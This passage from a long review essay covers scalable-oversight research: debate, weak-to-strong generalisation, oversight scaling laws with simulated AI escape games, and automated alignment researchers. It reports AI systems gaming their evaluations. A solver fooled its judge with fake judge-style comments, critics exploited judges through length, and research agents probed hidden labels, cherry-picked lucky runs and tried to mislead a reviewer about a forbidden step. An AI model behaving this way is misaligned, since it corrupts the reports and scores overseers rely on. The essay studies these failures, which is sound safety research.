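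The researchers also had to measure the participants' abilities. Each test had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for scoring well above the model without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The exclusions preserved the design, which required the model to be more capable than the participants, but they also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The results therefore depend on four people per test, who saw the correct answer after each question, as real supervisors would not. Even with this feedback, when their combined vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

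Sandwiching tasks also go out of date, because models eventually catch up with the experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, in a 2026 search for test questions, most benchmarks either were too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

People are slow and expensive to study, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels and then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model usually did better than its supervisor, although it could have copied the mistakes. The researchers explain that a large model has already learned a lot about the task from its training text, so the supervisor only has to draw this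 knowledge out.

To measure how much knowledge the weak labels draw out, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. The accuracy of this copy is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 72% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. The model has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. If the ceiling were 75%, the PGR would be 0.8, and if it were 90%, the PGR would be 0.4. Researchers therefore need to know the ceiling to tell whether weak supervision has drawn out most of what the model can do or less than half of it.

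Careless capability measurement also distorts the PGR. If researchers train the ceiling model badly, they underestimate the ceiling and the oversight method looks better than it is. When the two models are close in ability, even small errors change the PGR substantially. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 64%, an error of one percentage point in the result changes the PGR by 0.25. Researchers therefore have to choose pairs of models with a large gap in ability.

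Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which needed about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Language tasks.** On 22 standard tests, the weakest supervisor and the strongest student had a median PGR of about 0.25. This rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also rewarded the student for trusting its own predictions over the weak labels.
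- **Chess puzzles.** PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the gap was small. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels, helped with larger gaps.
- **Reward modelling.** When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

For people to supervise stronger systems with RLHF, reward modelling has to work. The researchers concluded from its poor results that simple RLHF will probably scale badly to superhuman models. They could not have reached this conclusion about safety without measuring the ceiling.

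Even the better results may be too optimistic. Text written by people probably contains questions much like the test questions, which makes the relevant knowledge easy to draw out, while superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, found that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and warned against training the strong model for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had seen this problem on the language tasks, where stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR. But finding that moment takes correct labels, which a supervisor of superhuman systems would not have.

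The newest results are much higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested methods on data about which chat answers people prefer, using two small Qwen models chosen partly for the large gap in ability between them. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97 on held-out data.

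This does not yet mean that weak supervision works in general. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. One method that relied on the strong model's own initial guesses worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were worse. On the mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct. Choosing that answer raises PGR without using the supervisor, so a high score is evidence about oversight only once someone has ruled out such shortcuts.

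### Debate with weak judges

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate helped people answer questions about stories they had not read, but perhaps only because the debaters quoted the stories. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters but less skill. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and in six of them the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

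The researchers compared debate with two simpler arrangements. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. In direct answering, the judge works alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the researchers warned that this comparison was probably too easy for debate, because they had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Direct answering was a harder test. When only the debaters had the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, although giving the judge the text helped even more. On the text-only tasks with no hidden information, the result depended on the judge:

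| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

A judge's score when answering alone is an ordinary benchmark score. Without it, the experiment would have suggested that debate works everywhere.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading. In another version, the adviser chose which answer to defend and was right on 84% of the text-only tasks with no hidden information. A judge who always accepted its answer would also be right 84% of the time, without catching any errors. The judges in the experiment tended to accept the adviser's answer whether or not it was correct. In the matching version of debate, judges were a little worse at accepting correct answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers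 matters more for training, because a judge who accepts them rewards the model for giving them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

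| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

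The gains are in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution scores 74% on accuracy but only about 43 out of 100 on macro-F1.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gap in problem-solving does not predict where debate helps. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, but debate did not help. Debate helped a lot with Qwen3.5-122B, which was less than 9 points ahead of its judge. Researchers therefore have to measure the particular skill that the method relies on, not just which model is stronger.

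This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairs of models. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference.

The largest recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and first recorded each person's initial belief. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

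The rise from 41.3% would not be visible without the first measurement, but the low starting point is also a reason for caution. Each question had only two possible answers, so people who dropped their old beliefs and guessed at random would have risen to about 50%. The people who heard a single adviser started near 50% and could not have gained in this way. Starting points also complicate the comparison with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had far fewer errors to correct.

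### Debate as a training method

In all these debate experiments, the researchers only prompted the models to argue. The original proposal was to train models through debate, which gives them many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is like RLHF, but with an AI model as the judge.

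A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style math problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. In debate training, a second copy of the stronger model argued that each solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if the judge had written them. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers could detect the drop in accuracy because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of the training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

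| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The researchers report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, or 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points. They measure the gap from the accuracy achieved by training with the judge alone, without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues measure it from the supervisor's own accuracy. Here the supervisor is the judge, which solved 66.7% of the problems itself. Measured from that accuracy, training with the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%. Both measures are correct, but they are not comparable, and readers need the underlying accuracies to convert between them.

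The gain of two percentage points is small. The more useful result is that accuracy lasts, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. This result came only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote very long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They have tested the method only on mathematics.

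### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict the chance of successful oversight from the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They set up four games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. The other two games are the party game Mafia and a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it.

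Each model has an Elo rating in each role, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind has a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with a rating of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model cannot improve further. The slopes show which side gains more from extra ability. More capable models were better judges of debates but not more persuasive debaters, which is good for oversight. In the game with hidden flaws, Houdini gained more than the Guard. More capable Houdinis did not hide their flaws any better, but they more often wrote flaws that worked. This is easy to mistake for growing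 skill at deception, and the researchers could tell the difference only by measuring programming ability separately.

They also calculated what happens when people oversee a strong system in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed. Two stages with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 64%, which is better than one large step with a 60% chance but worse than one with a 70% chance. With the best number of stages and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chances of success were:

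| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's high figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates also depend on the straight lines continuing beyond the models tested, and on models told to deceive behaving like models that deceive without being told to.

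A more basic problem is that the researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which Ren and colleagues had found to be only moderately correlated with capabilities. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect and suspect that they partly reflect how well a model suits human preferences. If so, it is unclear what a 400-point gap means.

Newer work suggests that no single rating will be enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic's skill at checking solutions mattered more than its lead in solving problems. The form of the debate also matters. In the 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver fooled this weaker judge sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level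 the normal judge reached with a single critique. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge.

### When oversight research improves the models

Results from oversight research are also used to train more capable models. OpenAI's CriticGPT is the clearest example. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's code. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each bug. The researchers then knew what a good critique should contain, even for programs with no simple test, so they could train a critic to find the bugs.

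CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on each program. The researchers estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training to find as many as CriticGPT did. They knew that a tool for finding bugs can also help attackers, but did not think CriticGPT was good enough to affect computer security much. The project aimed to improve human supervision, but it also produced a large gain in a commercially valuable skill.

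The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Part of the difference may be because the critic had picked out the answers most likely to contain a problem.

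McAleese and colleagues assumed that correcting the data makes a better model, because testing this by training one model with the critic's help and another without it would have cost too much. They noted that the assumption could fail if a critic removed some human biases but introduced new consistent ones that made training worse. The gains reported in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* later provided some evidence for the assumption.

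AI graders may have a larger effect. Reinforcement learning has worked very well on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method's usefulness depends on having a correct answer for comparison, and nobody has one for an essay or advice. Developers increasingly give a grading model a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for naming the likely causes and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except name the causes gets 7 out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

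*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that checking a known answer is a special case of scoring with a rubric, where the rubric has a single criterion and a program applies it. Developers can therefore use similar training for tasks with known answers and for open-ended ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combined checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. Another system builds a separate rubric for each question from material on the web.

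It is harder to say how much of this progress comes from alignment research. Anthropic introduced AI feedback partly to make its assistant harmless, and a rubric splits a hard judgement into easier ones, much as iterated amplification does. But companies also had a commercial reason to build graders for open-ended work and might have done so without that research. A commenter on *Quick thoughts* made the same prediction about superhuman training techniques in general.

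The debate training experiments suggest why alignment researchers might still be needed. The solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell, so a company that watched only the grader's scores would have thought training was going well. Scalable oversight is meant to catch failures that neither the grader nor the customer can see, and commercial developers have less reason to look for them.

### Measuring a capability without increasing it

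Most of these experiments did not make any model more capable. Bowman and colleagues let people talk to an existing assistant. The 2024 debate study, Carro and colleagues' work, and Engels and colleagues' games all relied on prompting. Measuring how many exam questions a model can answer does not help it answer more, so a researcher could accept all these measurements and still follow Hendrycks's rule against raising general capabilities.

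However, the search for strong baselines may also reveal better ways to use a model. Bowman and colleagues reported that participants got better answers by asking the model for definitions first, or by presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question. The researchers thought this could lead to automatic ways of getting more out of a model.

Weak-to-strong training is harder to classify. In the example with 60%, 72% and 80%, it does not raise the 80% ceiling, so in one sense the model has gained nothing. But a developer without correct labels can now get 72% from the model instead of 60%. A commenter on *Quick thoughts* argued that this kind of gain matters less for safety than it seems, because the main danger comes from training bigger models. The commenter added that making a model of a given size more useful may even reduce the risk. Someone who worries mainly about commercial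 races would count the 12-point gain as acceleration.

The gain also depends on the task. On mathematics problems, debate training reached 74.7% and training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so a developer who has the answers would not choose debate. Debate would improve on existing methods only for tasks whose answers developers cannot check. People also need the most help supervising those tasks, so the safety benefit and the acceleration would probably occur together.

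Oversight researchers could avoid this by never training models, but they would miss important results. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that prompting gives little evidence about how well an oversight method works in training. The later training runs showed that critics learn to exploit the judge, which no prompting experiment had established. Researchers don't need the most capable models for this work, however. The model trained in the 2026 experiments was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, when Google already offered the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A modest model may not discover the tricks that a superhuman one would, though.

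Developers can also choose how to use an oversight method that works. Krueger suggested in *Quick thoughts* that they could use it as a filter and deploy a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help. Suppose people working alone approve 40% of unsafe systems and people with AI help approve 10%. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of unsafe systems would pass both checks. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because the same people take part in both checks, and the filter would also reject some safe systems. But the system under review would not be trained on the better judgements, so they would not make it more capable. The same judgements would make good training data, however, and a company that already had them would be under commercial pressure to train on them.

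## Making models better at alignment research on purpose

Oversight research often makes models more capable as a side effect. Some alignment researchers now want to deliberately improve the specific skills that models need for alignment research. They expect AI systems to do much of this research soon, and worry that the systems will be far better at building AI than at judging whether it is safe.

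The skills AI systems are weak at limit how much they can speed up research. If AI systems do a share *s* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Automating 90% of the work makes the project ten times faster, but automating half makes it only twice as fast. If half of alignment research consisted of questions that only argument can settle, systems that were excellent at experiments but poor at argument could at most double its speed.

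### Handing safety work to AI systems

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out the fullest version of this plan in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Deferring means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside threats such as reckless competitors, and making strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt and Stastny would much prefer to gain more time first, because deferring in a rush carries huge risks. They think deferring in a rush is still probably the best option left for a company that has only a short lead and cannot get more time.

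The plan needs systems that are not scheming, that is, not secretly working towards their own goals. They must also be competent at work that is hard to check, such as anticipating new safety problems and deciding when to slow down, and must sincerely try to do it well. An honest system could still fail at this work through poor judgement.

Greenblatt and Stastny want to hand alignment research over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no cleverer than top human experts. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme, easier to supervise and less able to take over if something goes wrong. They would still do a lot of work, since they might run more than 30 times as fast as people.

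These two preferences conflict because the work demands good judgement, and ordinary training mostly improves judgement by making the whole model more capable. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore propose improving the necessary skills separately, so that a less generally capable model can do the job.

The first systems would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which good enough systems make their successors more trustworthy and wiser, keeping the process on course. Marks's plan also involves successive AI generations. Greenblatt and Stastny call the extra effort needed to stay in the basin the deference-goodness tax. If reaching a new level of capability takes two months of research, and making systems at that level fit to defer to takes another month, the tax is 50%. It could be close to zero or well over 100%. They guess that, with a good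 start and about a month's lead, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. That figure assumes success at the hardest step. They are unsure that the basin exists, but fairly confident that something like it does.

A forum writer sympathetic to the plan used rough numbers to explain why it doesn't rely on scalable oversight for everything. In the writer's example, a rival is three months from very rapid AI progress, and handling this safely requires 25 to 125 years of human intellectual work. The AI systems must then work 100 to 500 times as fast as people do now. The writer thought they could, by thinking 50 times faster, working around the clock and running in much larger numbers. But if people had to understand and check everything, methods such as debate might allow a tenfold speed-up at best, which would produce only two and a half years of work in three months.

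Better conceptual skills help in this model only if the company responds well to them. A company that hands over once its AI models reach a set level of judgement can stop at a smaller, safer model. One that trains until a fixed date gets the same large model with some extra skill, part of which might help the model scheme. If the company never hands over, people checking the work remain the bottleneck, so the extra skill achieves little. The same writer warned that an early mistake would be worse than a late one, because it would rule out other rescues such as international coordination or a rival's failure.

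Other arguments for selective capability gains have different goals. Wei Dai has suggested making AI systems better at strategy so that they could help arrange a pause, while acknowledging that this requires aligned systems and could make matters worse. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* considers which type of AI becomes superhuman first. Suppose a language model has a 70% chance of coming first and would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, while some other type has a 30% chance and would carry a 60% risk. The total risk is 32%. Cutting the risk from language models by a tenth lowers the total to 30.6%, but making them a tenth more likely to come first lowers it to 29.2%. The essay warns against taking these figures seriously, since the two changes may not be equally easy. The calculation also omits any harm from superhuman AI arriving sooner.

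### Measuring conceptual reasoning

Anyone who wants to improve a skill selectively needs a way to measure it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions that have little evidence and no practical way to verify the answer, so that one has to rely heavily on argument. Researchers at Redwood and Anthropic built the index from three benchmarks:

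| Benchmark | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments about 560 texts | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences that ought to be consistent | 567 checked constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench capabilities | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | 100 |

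Experts disagree about the answers to philosophical questions, so LMCA tests how well models judge arguments instead. People can often agree that an argument is weak even when they disagree about its conclusion. Human raters score each argument on seven dimensions, including its centrality to the position, strength, correctness and overall quality. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model can therefore overrate every argument by the same amount without losing points, but it loses points if it rates bad arguments above good ones.

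Even an ideal judge would not match noisy human ratings exactly. To estimate the noise, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Their agreement suggested a ceiling of about 85 for this part of the index. The other two parts have ceilings of 100, so the weighted ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

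ACCoRD checks whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other. For example, a model might give a 30% chance that a company pauses its training, and a 40% chance that both the company and a rival pause. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, so at least one of them is wrong. The researchers used AI to generate nearly 14,000 such constraints, but count only the 567 they checked themselves. Passing is weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that always answered 50% would satisfy the rule in this example.

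The decision theory questions are about how an agent should choose when others can predict its behaviour or when it interacts with near copies of itself. AI systems may often face such situations because developers run many copies of the same model. A separate set of 130 questions measures models' attitudes to decision theory and does not count towards the index.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Newer models have since appeared. Claude Fable 5 was right 98% of the time on the decision theory questions, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in the other two benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating about a year after publication.

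Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 as companies released more capable models, which suggests that much of the improvement in conceptual reasoning comes with general progress. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks and not on this one, so scores track general ability only loosely. Nobody has yet shown that training aimed at the index raises scores without also raising general ability.

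The index also relies heavily on a few people's judgement. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote most of the decision theory questions, rated the other 16. High agreement with them is useful if they reason well, but a model trained to score highly might learn their blind spots too. RLHF has the same weakness when it trains a model on the approval of a particular group.

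### Automated alignment researchers

Companies have started with alignment research that a program can score. In the weak-to-strong experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap and people recovered 23%. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, and they posted their findings on a shared forum. They worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

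The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much of the gap as the people had. A fixed sequence of steps also made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from running a small test of an idea before committing to it. On new kinds of data, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code.

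The agents also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted their predictions and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Only a very strict limit on submissions prevented this. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, and concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations that agents cannot exploit.

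Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went on to study faults that matter more directly in deployed models. For each of ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

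The agents tried to raise several benchmarks at once. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. This discouraged agents from doing well on one benchmark at the expense of the others.

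| Fault | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power-seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The best methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They did well on most tests with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through long, adversarial conversations. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only fitted the original benchmarks. However, the weakest results include those for sycophancy and concealing uncertainty, two of the faults that would do the most damage in an adviser whose work people cannot check.

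For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

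The agents performed similarly in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. But even the runs without one relied on human ideas, because every run began with a literature survey. The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one known technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In ten, they built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became the reported method for any fault. Many of the agents' intentions were visible in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warned that this might not be true of future models.

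Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%.

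This is impressive, but the test favoured Sonnet 5. It optimised for the same kind of audit that produced its final score, while Anthropic's full training has to address many other faults. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the capabilities index the researchers used, so the experiment shows little about supervision across a large gap in ability.

Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It fits the evidence better because the method needs a benchmark for each fault and the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also checked that a method did not lower scores in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, but a method that raised those scores would have passed, even though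 Hendrycks's rule might exclude it.

The agents in both experiments were ordinary Claude models, improved mainly for other purposes and not trained specifically for alignment research. This weakens the case for outsiders to improve models' experimental skills, but it makes conceptual skills look more important, because experiments are the part of alignment research that AI systems can already help with.

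### Research that nobody can score

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why success on benchmarks may not extend to all of alignment research. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people judge it. Some tasks have a score to improve, as in the Anthropic experiments. Normal science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging it through experiments. With conceptual research, people can often do little more than think about an argument and decide whether it seems right.

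People already disagree about which human-written alignment research is good, and they have less evidence for judging research written by AI systems. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually knows that the colleague was trying to get things right, but may not know this about a model trained to produce work that people approve of. Carlsmith therefore wants evaluators to examine both the work and how the system produced it.

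Carlsmith's plan is to automate in stages. AI systems would first do a lot of experimental work, including research on oversight, on how training generalises and on detecting scheming. The results would help people judge AI systems well enough to trust them with conceptual questions. Carlsmith calls a system that can safely do alignment research at the level of top experts an alignment MVP, short for minimum viable product. Building one can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. He thinks the MVP is probably much easier.

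He expects companies to work on many of the same evaluation problems, because those problems also hold back automation elsewhere. But the solutions might come too late to help alignment research. He also worries that alignment has few experts, few good training examples and too little of the dull, task-specific work that makes an AI system useful in a new area. Projects like the Conceptual Reasoning Index do this work, which does not require a new way of training models.

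*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research could produce misleading safety assessments even if no system is scheming. One problem is correlated errors. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. If they share a blind spot, all five can miss it 20% of the time. An assessment that assumed independence would then badly underestimate the chance of missing the fault, even if it reported every test result accurately. Human researchers make this mistake too, but the paper gives reasons to expect that errors in AI-produced research will be harder to find. One is that, because of training, AI research is more strongly optimised for human approval than human research is.

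*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, adds that alignment researchers often cannot learn safely from failure. A capabilities team can train a model, see that it performs badly and try again, but an alignment team cannot safely test whether a powerful system would seize control by giving it the chance. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argued that a company can ultimately judge its capabilities research by revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

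Some researchers hope to train AI systems in good habits of inquiry, even where nobody can grade the conclusions. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* suggests rewarding them for updating sensibly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties, on questions where graders have no strong opinions. Developers could train a system only on material from before 2020 and check whether it rediscovers later results. The approach assumes that the systems start out mostly honest and stay that way as the work gets harder.

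Critics in the discussion thought it would produce "slop", which one of them defined as work with subtle faults that is hard to tell from good work. Another commenter was more optimistic about limited systems and guessed that AI able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of its own, could make safety work 5 to 10 times faster. By the earlier formula, such tasks would have to make up at least 80 to 90% of the work. A critic thought the share would have to be above 90%, because people also have to follow the details of an experiment to learn from it, and doubted that nearly that much of the work of understanding intelligence is routine. Much of the disagreement about whether models need better conceptual skills is about this percentage.

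### The case against selective acceleration

A critic on LessWrong accepts that some philosophical skills may be more useful for alignment than for AI development, but thinks accelerating them is a bad bet. Current models reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when there is no correct answer to learn from. These weaknesses hold back AI research as well as alignment research, so fixing them could speed up both. Designing a new kind of network, for instance, may require good ideas about questions with no known answer. The critic sees this overlap as a warning, whereas *Anti-Slop Interventions?* had earlier treated the two fields' shared interest in reducing slop as an opportunity.

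The critic also expects successful techniques to spread. Asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it worked in many areas and helped lead to today's reasoning models. If someone made models better at philosophy, a company could apply the method to AI research, even with only a vague description of it.

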